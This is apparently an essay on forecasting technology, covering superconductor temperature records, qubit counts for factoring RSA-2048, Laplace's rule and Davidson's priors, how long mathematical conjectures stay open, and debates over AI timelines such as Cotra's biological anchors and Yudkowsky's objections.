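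Many physicists thought it would never get there. In a superconductor, electrons form pairs. In the kinds known before 1986, vibrations of the crystal's atoms supply the attraction between them. In 1972 Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson argued that this attraction could not become very strong. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity*, a memoir by a physicist who trained in Ginzburg's group in Moscow, published in 2007, gives a simplified version of their argument. The critical temperature is roughly

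θ × exp(−1 / [λ/(1 + λ) − μ*]), where μ* = μ / [1 + μ ln(E/θ)]

Here λ is the strength of the attraction, μ is the strength of the electrons' repulsion, and θ and E are the typical energies of the vibrations and the electrons, expressed as temperatures. The atoms move slowly, so the distortion one electron causes can attract another after the first has gone. This reduces the effective repulsion from μ to μ*. Faster vibrations raise θ but weaken this effect, so some value of θ is best.

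The argument then assumes that λ cannot exceed μ, because the crystal would otherwise be unstable. With λ equal to μ and the best θ, the highest possible critical temperature is

E × exp(−4 − 3/λ)

If E is 116,000 K, a typical value for a metal, this gives 5 K for λ = 0.5 and 39 K for λ = 0.75.

The argument's weak point was its assumption about stability. David Kirzhnits and his colleagues in Moscow showed that the correct condition is less strict, and that many ordinary materials are stable even though they violate the assumed one. According to Moussa and Cohen, in *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*, Cohen and Anderson derived a limit of about 10 K from this assumption in their 1972 paper, but dismissed it as too simple. They concluded instead that very strong attraction would tend to turn a metal into an insulator.

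The physicist William McMillan had predicted another well-known ceiling, a maximum of 30 to 40 K. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* traces his figure to the materials he had studied. His ceiling therefore had the same weakness as Newcomb's argument against flying machines, which also rested on a survey of what was already known. Yet *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature* (2021) describes an almost total belief, by 1986, that the usual mechanism could not go beyond 30 to 40 K.

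In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. The temperature was only modestly ahead of the trend, but the material was very surprising. In 1987 a related compound containing yttrium reached 93 K, a further rise of 58 degrees that would have taken 141 years at the old rate. Extrapolating the trend had put superconductivity at liquid-nitrogen temperatures 118 years too late, and the supposed ceiling was less than half the temperature reached.

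There may have been an earlier sign in the 1970s, when Aleksander Rusakov saw hints of superconductivity at up to 90 K in copper chloride under pressure. Nobody could reproduce them reliably, and the effect became harder to see as the samples improved. Ginzburg bet a case of cognac on whether it was real. The memoir suggests, with hindsight, that the bad samples contained traces of a copper oxide superconductor. At the time, the effect looked much more like an error than a breakthrough because it disappeared in cleaner samples.

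The copper oxides, or cuprates, did not prove that the ceiling for ordinary superconductors was wrong, since most physicists think that something other than vibrations pairs the electrons in them. But the ceiling was wrong for ordinary superconductors as well. Moussa and Cohen explain that for strong attraction the critical temperature grows with

√λ × vibration frequency

and that the stronger attraction also slows the vibrations until the crystal becomes unstable. The limit is therefore proportional to the frequency the vibrations would have without this slowing, and it is higher for light atoms with stiff bonds. Hence each class of material has its own ceiling. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) puts it at about 25 K for the compounds that were the best known superconductors in 1972. Cohen eventually accepted the criticism of his original argument,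 but Anderson never did, according to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025).

### Superconductors found by calculation

In 1968 the physicist Neil Ashcroft predicted that hydrogen, which has the lightest atoms, would superconduct at high temperatures if enough pressure turned it into a metal. Experimenters could not reach that pressure, so in 2004 he proposed using compounds rich in hydrogen, in which the other atoms already partly compress the hydrogen.

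Progress was slow until computers could predict which crystals would form. *The road to room-temperature conventional superconductivity* (2019) recounts that a theoretical paper predicted the composition, structure, pressure and critical temperature of a hydrogen sulphide a few months before experimenters found that it superconducts at 203 K. Another group predicted superconductivity at 235 K in a calcium hydride in 2012, and experiments confirmed it above 200 K a decade later. *Road to Room-Temperature Superconductivity* (2019) reported signs of superconductivity above 260 K in a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen.

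The highest critical temperature claimed so far is for a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen. *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports critical temperatures between 271 and 298 K. The team had earlier calculated 296 K at 250 gigapascals, about 2.5 million times atmospheric pressure. They measured zero resistance in two samples, and in several samples a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as it should in a superconductor. But the samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small to test whether the material expels magnetic fields, the other standard sign of superconductivity.

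A follow-up paper from the same group, *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026), still cited the result as a preprint in January. Caution is sensible until another laboratory repeats the result, since *Nature* has retracted two earlier claims of superconductivity near room temperature in hydrides. The successes also don't show how often such calculations are right. Theorists have predicted superconductivity at 473 K in a compound of lithium, magnesium and hydrogen, but nobody has confirmed it.

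None of this helps with power cables, which have to work at ordinary pressure. At that pressure, the record reached 133 K in 1993, in a cuprate containing mercury. AI Impacts puts the rate of progress after the 1987 jump at 5.7 K a year. A forecaster who extended that rate from 1993 would have expected room-temperature superconductors in 2021, but the record stayed at 133 K for more than three decades.

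The ambient-pressure record finally rose when Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues squeezed the same cuprate to about 190,000 atmospheres, cooled it to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (2026) reports that the sample kept a critical temperature of 151 K. The improvement is fragile. Warming another sample to room temperature lowered its critical temperature from 147 to 143 K.

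### An idea that lowers the threshold

A new idea can also make a technology feasible sooner by making the project easier. The security of much of the world's encrypted data depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, which are 2,048 bits long in the common standard RSA-2048. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in combinations of zero and one. But errors occur in about one of every thousand operations on real qubits, and the calculation takes billions of operations.

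The threshold theorem, which several groups proved in the late 1990s, shows that this need not be fatal. If the error rate of each operation is below a certain limit, engineers can combine many physical qubits into one "logical" qubit and make its errors as rare as they like. In a widely studied scheme, the surface code, the limit is about 1 percent. A logical qubit made from a grid d qubits wide uses about 2d² physical qubits, and its error rate per round is roughly

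0.1 × (physical error rate / limit)^((d + 1)/2)

With a physical error rate of 0.1 percent and a code distance of d = 25, about 1,250 physical qubits give a logical error rate of one in a hundred trillion. Like Shannon's theorem about noisy channels, the threshold theorem shows what is possible, and it holds only if real errors behave as it assumes. In 2024 Google reported that it had enlarged its logical qubit twice and that the error rate had roughly halved each time.

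The theorem doesn't fix the number of qubits that factoring requires, and estimates of that number have fallen quickly from about a billion in 2012. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under one million qubits running for less than a week, assuming the same error rate. Better arithmetic had cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to around 1,400, and he had found denser ways to store the idle ones. A February 2026 preprint from the company Iceberg Quantum put the total below 100,000, but its error-correcting codes need connections between distant qubits, which are harder to build.

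If the number of good enough qubits in a machine doubled every two years, cutting the number required from 20 million to one million would mean a machine had enough 8.6 years sooner. Cutting it to 100,000 instead would make that 15 years. A forecaster who tracked only the hardware would have missed this.

Part of the reduction in qubits between 2019 and 2025 came from letting the machine run longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million for a week is 168 million. This trade-off suits someone who wants to read one old message more than someone who needs to break thousands of keys.

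From 2012 to 2025, the threshold halved about every 16 months. At that pace, it would drop below 1,400 physical qubits in about 2037, fewer than the number of logical qubits in Gidney's method. The decline must slow before then, unless someone finds a method that also needs fewer logical qubits.

### Breakthroughs that leave a trend smooth

Many celebrated inventions barely changed the trends people expected them to transform. AI Impacts found that penicillin's arrival did not produce a jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. Doctors already had an effective drug, and deaths had begun their fastest fall slightly before penicillin was in wide use. Penicillin's great advantage may have been that it was much less unpleasant to take, which the death rate reflects only indirectly.

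AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the current era of AI, was also less than ten years ahead of trend, measured by error rate. But the contest had only two earlier years of results, so this is a weak test. Chess program ratings are better evidence because they cover more than thirty years. Progress was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

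Some inventions change the slope of a trend without causing much of a jump. The speed record for cars had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the rate increased to 164 miles per hour a year. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. For a forecaster, a change in slope can matter more than a jump, because it shifts the predicted date more the further off the target is.

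Jumps also tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with such changes, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. She infers that someone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. That progress can be brief. Egyptian builders followed the Pyramid of Djoser with four successively taller pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

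## Can the date of a missing idea be forecast?

A date extrapolated from existing methods will be too late if an unexpected new method speeds up the work. It can also be too early if the project needs an idea that nobody has had yet. The 2034 date for the battery airliner will be an example if it depends on a new battery chemistry. Some philosophers have argued that nobody can predict when such an idea will come.

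### Popper's argument

Popper did more than distinguish trends from laws. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he argued that nobody can predict the course of history at all. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post that quotes the preface, sets out the steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
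3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism, the attempt to find such a theory, is misconceived.

Step 1 is hard to deny, since nobody could have predicted the end of the Second World War without knowing about nuclear fission. The argument therefore depends on step 2. Popper defends it by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a physicist in 1900 could have described fission and given good grounds for believing in it, fission would have been part of the physics of 1900.

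Popper admitted that this argument was not a proof, but said he had one. The proof was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results. He applied the proof to whole societies as well as to individuals.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because describing the concept would already be inventing it.

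### Predicting that someone will find an answer

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know and we don't, then of course we don't know any of it. Similarly, students can't know the answers to exam questions whose answers they don't know, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection is sound, but it doesn't help a forecaster much. As the article accepts, people have made many discoveries that nobody anticipated, which is good evidence that there will be more.

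A more useful reply is that people can predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. In the early 20th century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. After 1948, an engineer could have predicted that somebody would find a practical code close to Shannon's limit and said exactly how to recognise one. Without mentioning the wheel, MacIntyre's forecaster could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads than dragging them.

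Popper's proof doesn't rule out such a forecast either. Even if a society can't work out the content of its future discoveries, it may still be able to estimate the chance that a discovery of a given kind will come within 20 years.

But part of the argument still holds. Someone who doesn't know the missing idea can't list the steps towards it, so they can't measure progress or extrapolate a trend. They also can't say how much the new method will cost or how well it will work. And they can only predict a solution to a problem that somebody has already noticed. In 1850 nobody could have predicted the date of quantum mechanics, because nobody knew the facts it would explain.

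Popper limited his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and he allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. His argument therefore applies much less to a ten-year forecast of solar module prices than to a predicted date for a room-temperature superconductor that works at ordinary pressure. For the superconductor, a forecaster can give little more than a probability based on how long similar problems have taken.

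### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, make a similar distinction between projects that need "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, and projects that need "insight", meaning an unexpected new idea. They think people are fairly good at predicting grind. Video games, for example, take a good deal of creative work and often come out late, but seldom absurdly late. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

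Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law perhaps the ultimate example of grind. Yet chipmakers needed plenty of new ideas to sustain it, including the hafnium insulator and the water between lens and silicon. Their progress was still predictable because it didn't depend on any one idea arriving on time. If a project consists of n equal steps in sequence, each with a constant chance of completion per year, and the whole project takes T years on average, the standard deviation of the total time is

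T / √n

If a project is expected to take 30 years, the standard deviation of the time it takes is 30 years if it depends on a single step, but only 3 years if it has a hundred small steps. So the difference between grind and insight is partly how much of the wait depends on a single step.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that a forecast based on grind, meaning sustained work without new insights, should be accepted only if the forecaster makes a good case that grind is enough. They criticise predictions that human-level AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Extrapolating the hardware trend gives a date for the hardware, but the forecaster often hasn't shown that no further insight is needed.

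One way to tell whether a project needs a new idea or only grind is to ask engineers for a complete design and look for parts they can describe only by what the parts must do. In 1933 the element Szilard needed for his chain reaction was such a part, and no amount of money spent on reactors would have supplied it. By the end of 1942 a reactor had run, and most of the remaining work on the bomb was grind. But in 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos unexpectedly found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the simple gun design they had planned, so they had to develop a much harder design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium.

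How results respond to effort is also evidence of whether an idea is missing. Battery makers who spend more on research usually get a measurable improvement. The record for superconductors at ordinary pressure stayed at 133 K for three decades despite much research, which suggests that an idea was missing. This evidence is weaker, because in McNerney's model a single component that is hard to improve can also stall progress for long periods without any change in the kind of work required.

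Experts might seem the best people to judge how close an insight is. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is well known for reporting that experts' dates for human-level AI looked just like those of non-experts, but AI Impacts traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. The pair had read one column as showing who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. As a result, Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both agree that it was a mistake.

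Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The groups seem to differ, but he warned that the data were very sparse, and a difference doesn't show that either group is accurate. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known predictions in detail and concluded that models do better than expert judgement and that predictions of every type should be stated with more uncertainty.

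### Laplace's rule

A simple model uses only the fact that people have tried for n years and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it to estimate how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Assume that the chance of success in any year is a fixed but unknown number p, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives

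∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that the next m years will also fail, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of success within m more years is therefore

m / (n + m + 1)

After 50 failed years, the chance of success within the next 20 is 20/71, or 28 percent. The chance of success in the next year alone is 1/52, or about 2 percent. The median wait after n failed years is n + 1 more years, so a problem unsolved for 50 years has an even chance of staying unsolved for another 51. The average wait is infinite, because the forecaster can never rule out that p, the yearly chance of success, is extremely small.

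### Davidson's refinement

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He counted 64 years without success since the field's founding in 1956. The rule then gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036, which he considered too high.

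The problem with the rule is that it starts out too optimistic. Before anyone has tried, it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast. A long record of failure makes the choice of unit almost irrelevant, but it doesn't fully correct the initial optimism. After 50 failed years, the chance of success within the next 20 is 28 percent when counting in years and 29 percent when counting in months.

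Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version, the chance of success within m years after n failures becomes

m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule. Other values give very different answers:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance within 20 years, at the outset | Chance within the next 20 years, after 50 failed years |
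|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 28% |
| 1/50 | 29% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Someone who always expected a long wait learns little from 50 years of failure. The forecaster can also decide how firmly to hold the initial estimate. If it was 1/100, 50 failures lower it to 1/150 in the simplest version, 1/105 if the forecaster held it very firmly, and 1/600 if very loosely. Davidson finds both extremes unreasonable.

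To choose N, he looked at similar cases, such as the record of serious research fields in achieving their main aims. He listed 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years, and made some allowance for the failures he left out. For AGI he preferred a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. Using 1/300 lowers the estimate for 2036 from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

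### Start date, prior and effort

The start of the failed years is often unclear. In 1900, someone forecasting powered flight could have counted from Leonardo's sketches of around 1490, George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799, or Otto Lilienthal's first glides in 1891. For success within ten years, Laplace's rule gives 2 percent, 9 percent and 50 percent respectively. Davidson's refinement, with a first-year chance of 1/100, narrows the range to between 2 and 8 percent. The start date then matters less, but the forecast depends more on the first-year chance, which the forecaster has to guess. In this case, counting from Lilienthal's glides and using Laplace's higher first-year chance would have given the best forecast.

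A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method useless, arguing that the idea of a clear-cut "first trial" makes no sense. Davidson partly avoids this problem because he can set the initial chance by estimating how likely success was within a longer period, such as the first 20 years, so the length of a single trial hardly matters. But that estimate still depends on which past projects the forecaster considers similar, which Davidson acknowledges is highly subjective.

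Counting each calendar year as one trial also ignores how many people were working on the problem. Suppose the number of researchers has doubled every ten years for 50 years and keeps doing so. In the next 20 years, they will do about three times as much work as in the previous 50. If each researcher-year counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 76 percent chance of success in those 20 years, compared with 28 percent if each calendar year does.

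Davidson prefers to treat each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years as a trial, because ideas tend to get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage, the number of trials per year stays roughly constant, as it does when each calendar year is a trial. Counting this way raises the estimate if the field is growing faster than the fields used to choose N. Davidson thought AI research was, and his estimate rose from 4 percent to about 8 percent.

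Davidson also points out that the method leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to succeeding. In early 1939, a forecaster who counted only the years of failure would have ignored the discovery of fission.

### How long do conjectures stay open?

Mathematical conjectures provide some data on waiting times, because a conjecture states exactly what is missing and historians can usually date both the question and the answer. The waits vary widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists waits of 8 years for a proof of the Adams conjecture, 24 for the Weil conjectures, 60 for the Burnside conjecture and 78 for the Heawood conjecture.

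Averaging the waits for solved problems would make the typical wait look too short, because it leaves out the problems still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used a Wikipedia list of 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The data roughly fitted a constant 1 percent chance per year of a conjecture being settled, or an average wait of 100 years. But other curves fitted about as well. The number of new conjectures had also grown by about 2 percent a year, roughly in line with world population, which made it hard to separate the underlying rate from growth in the number of mathematicians.

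In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics that takes into account how long unsolved problems have been open. She found that half of the conjectures remained open after 117 years, which corresponds to a resolution rate of about 0.6 percent a year. She also used conjectures from Wikipedia, so the two studies are not independent.

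Both rates are probably too low for problems in general, because the conjectures people remember tend to be hard ones. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them minor. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), 111 of the problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. The database then had nearly 1,000 entries, so about 7 percent changed status each year, although some of the solutions were old ones that people had rediscovered.

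If the yearly chance of an answer is constant, a problem's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. Under Laplace's rule, the chance falls with each year that passes without an answer. For a conjecture that has been open for 50 years, constant yearly chances of 0.6 and 1 percent give an 11 and 18 percent chance of an answer in the next 20 years, while Laplace's rule gives 28 percent.

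Hisano and Sornette also estimated a 41 percent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. This problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist*, based on only 18 solved problems, was about 50 percent. Hisano and Sornette say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant chance of 1 percent a year also gives 41 percent for the whole period from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012, 41 of those 53 years had already passed without an answer, and the same rate gives only 11 percent for the remaining 12. The problem was still open at the end of 2024.

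The rate can also change suddenly. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. At the start of that year, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of anyone settling it in 2026 at about 1 in 81.

One such event could be luck, but Quanta Magazine reports that AI helped solve many other Erdős problems within a few months. In one project, a Google DeepMind system solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. At 1 percent a year, solving that share would have taken about two and a half years. Past waiting times reflect how long human mathematicians took, so they are now a poor guide to problems that AI systems can attempt cheaply. Most mathematicians had also believed the 1946 conjecture was true, but it was false, so any forecast date for its proof would have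 been wrong.

### Combining the curve and the idea

Suppose a curve will reach a project's threshold in year 10, but the project also needs an insight with a hazard rate of 3 percent, meaning a 3 percent chance of being found each year if it hasn't been found yet. The chance that the insight is still missing after t years is 0.97^t, which is 74 percent after ten years. The chance that the project has both by year 10 is therefore 26 percent.

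The median wait for the insight is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.97 = 23 years

The project needs both the insight and the curve to reach the threshold, so its median date is also year 23. There is a 22 percent chance that it will still be waiting in year 50. If the curve reached the threshold in year 5 instead, the median date would not change. But if the curve took until year 40, there would be a 70 percent chance that the insight had already come, and the trend would usually determine the date.

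A hazard rate of 3 percent a year is optimistic compared with the 0.6 to 1 percent for notable conjectures, or the roughly 0.1 percent that Grace found for large jumps in technological trends. At 1 percent, the chance of having both by year 10 is 10 percent, and the median wait is 69 years.

The number of insights matters too. If each has a hazard rate of 3 percent and they are independent, the chances are:

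| What the project needs besides the curve | Chance that everything is in place by year 10 |
|---|---|
| Any one of three insights | 60% |
| One particular insight | 26% |
| Two insights that people can look for at the same time | 7% |
| Two insights, where one search can start only after the other succeeds | 3% |

Forecasters often don't know whether the project needs an insight. If there is an even chance that steady work will be enough, the chance of success by year 10 rises to 63 percent and the median date is year 10, matching the trend forecast. But the average date is year 22, because the project may have to wait decades for the insight. Reporting only the median would hide this risk.

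The hazard rate is also uncertain. After 31 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 3 percent chance of the insight in the coming year, and this estimate falls with each further year of failure. The chance of the insight by year 10 is then 24 percent, close to the 26 percent from a constant 3 percent rate, but the median wait is 32 years instead of 23.

Progress along the curve sometimes affects the search for the insight, though these calculations assume it doesn't. Physicists made much faster progress with hydrogen-rich superconductors once computers could predict which crystals would form. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a year until the curve reaches its threshold in year 10 and 6 percent afterwards, the median date is about year 20. Speeding up the curve so that it reaches the threshold in year 5 would bring the median forward to about year 15.

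## How have the two kinds of argument fared on AI?

In 1989 the chess player David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. According to MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from AI, 28 of the 43 who answered gave a year after 1997, and one said "never". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, almost exactly when forecasters who extrapolated the steady improvement of chess programs had predicted.

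Extrapolation suited chess because programs and people can be rated on the same scale. A program should beat the champion at about the time its rating passes the champion's. Intelligence in general has no such scale, so anyone extending a trend to human-level AI has to get the threshold from somewhere else.

### Matching the computing power of the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) used the retina to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. The retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching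 the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of 100 million MIPS, but Moravec thought nobody would tie up such an expensive machine to do what any person can do. His threshold was therefore 100 million MIPS for about $1,000. He plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900. Its doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to about 12 months in the late 1990s, and he expected the curve to reach the threshold in the 2020s. Reaching it from 500 MIPS, his figure for the computers available to individual AI programs in 1998, would take 17.6 doublings. That gives 2016 if each doubling takes 12 months, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at 24.

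Moravec's hardware forecast did well. In 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,599 graphics card that performs about 83 trillion calculations a second. That is about 52 trillion per $1,000, within a factor of two of Moravec's threshold, although a graphics card can't run every kind of program at that speed.

Moravec expected machine intelligence to follow from greater computing power because AI had improved when researchers got faster computers. From 1960 to 1990 most of them worked with about 1 MIPS, and the field seemed stuck. He also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

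But MIRI notes that in 2003 another program, Deep Junior, played at Kasparov's level with a hundredth of Deep Blue's computing power. On Moravec's figures that would be about 30,000 MIPS, or about 1/3,300 of his estimate for the brain. The computing power a task needs depends on how well people know how to program it, so Deep Blue's result was weak evidence for the threshold.

### The cost of training

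Moravec's threshold covered running a mind but not training one. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, made training the threshold. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020:

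training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of samples needed to train the model. H, the horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

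Cotra took F to be about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P to be about 3 × 10¹⁴. If training needed one sample per parameter, each 30 subjective seconds long, it would take about 10³² operations. H, the sample length, was her biggest source of uncertainty, because she found any value from one second to several years plausible.

She considered six ways of using biology to set the threshold. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives her central estimates and the weight she put on each:

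| What training would take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network with a short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network with a medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network with a long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
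| As much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent was for the possibility that all six were much too low. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ operations.

Cotra built the curve from three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the operations required every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. This gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

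*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her range for the threshold covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questions whether such a calculation should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that no calculation of this kind can give a date. He accepts that human-level AI is possible, because human brains exist, and he expects people to build it eventually. But he thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power the job takes at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power is easy to plot.

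He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the current minimum.

He argues that the brain can't supply the missing number because machines use resources so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers could give a computer 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it once a computer can match the brain's number of operations. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and make up for it by working in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, so it may need far fewer operations for the same task.

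Yudkowsky therefore expected thresholds like Cotra's to be too high. He wrote that if human-level AI arrived in 2040, it would be by "some route that you don't know how to take". *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, notes that he gave few dates of his own, though he did offer even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

One reply is that Cotra's calculation still gives a rough latest date. Training a single enormous model is a brute-force method, and a method that needs less compute would only bring the date forward. Epoch AI calls this a "soft upper bound". The bound depends on the brute-force method working at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

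Cotra had also allowed for new ideas by including a trend of improvement in algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that new ideas do more than reduce the computing power that old methods need. If that were all they did, he argued, someone with the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing power could have matched the AI of 2021.

### What happened to Cotra's forecast

According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computing were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and Epoch AI later measured 200 percent. Her main source was a single study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, but at 200 percent a year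 the computing needed halves in less than eight months.

Effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra expected. The middle of her range is about 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Crossing that gap would take 20 years at the rate she expected and under 11 at the measured rate. Her date was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow. Alexander reports that when John Crox put the measured values into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, it gave a date of 2030.

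Yudkowsky had said that progress in knowledge was very hard to graph, and Cotra got this input most wrong, in the direction he expected. But her error was mostly in the rate. Alexander finds that AI has so far improved without the paradigm change Yudkowsky anticipated, and that effective computing power has remained a useful measure of progress.

That supports Cotra's curve, but her threshold is untested because no AI has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander says the corrected date of 2030 matches current expectations, but those expectations could be wrong too. He also can't tell whether averaging the six estimates was a good method or just a lucky one.

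### Smooth or abrupt progress

Yudkowsky also disagreed with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had advised Cotra, about how suddenly AI would advance. In a discussion published in November 2021, Christiano expected AI to transform the economy quickly but without a sudden break, because a slightly worse version of any powerful system would come first and people would already be making money from it. He had earlier predicted that the world economy would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump was much more likely, like the one that occurs when a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining.

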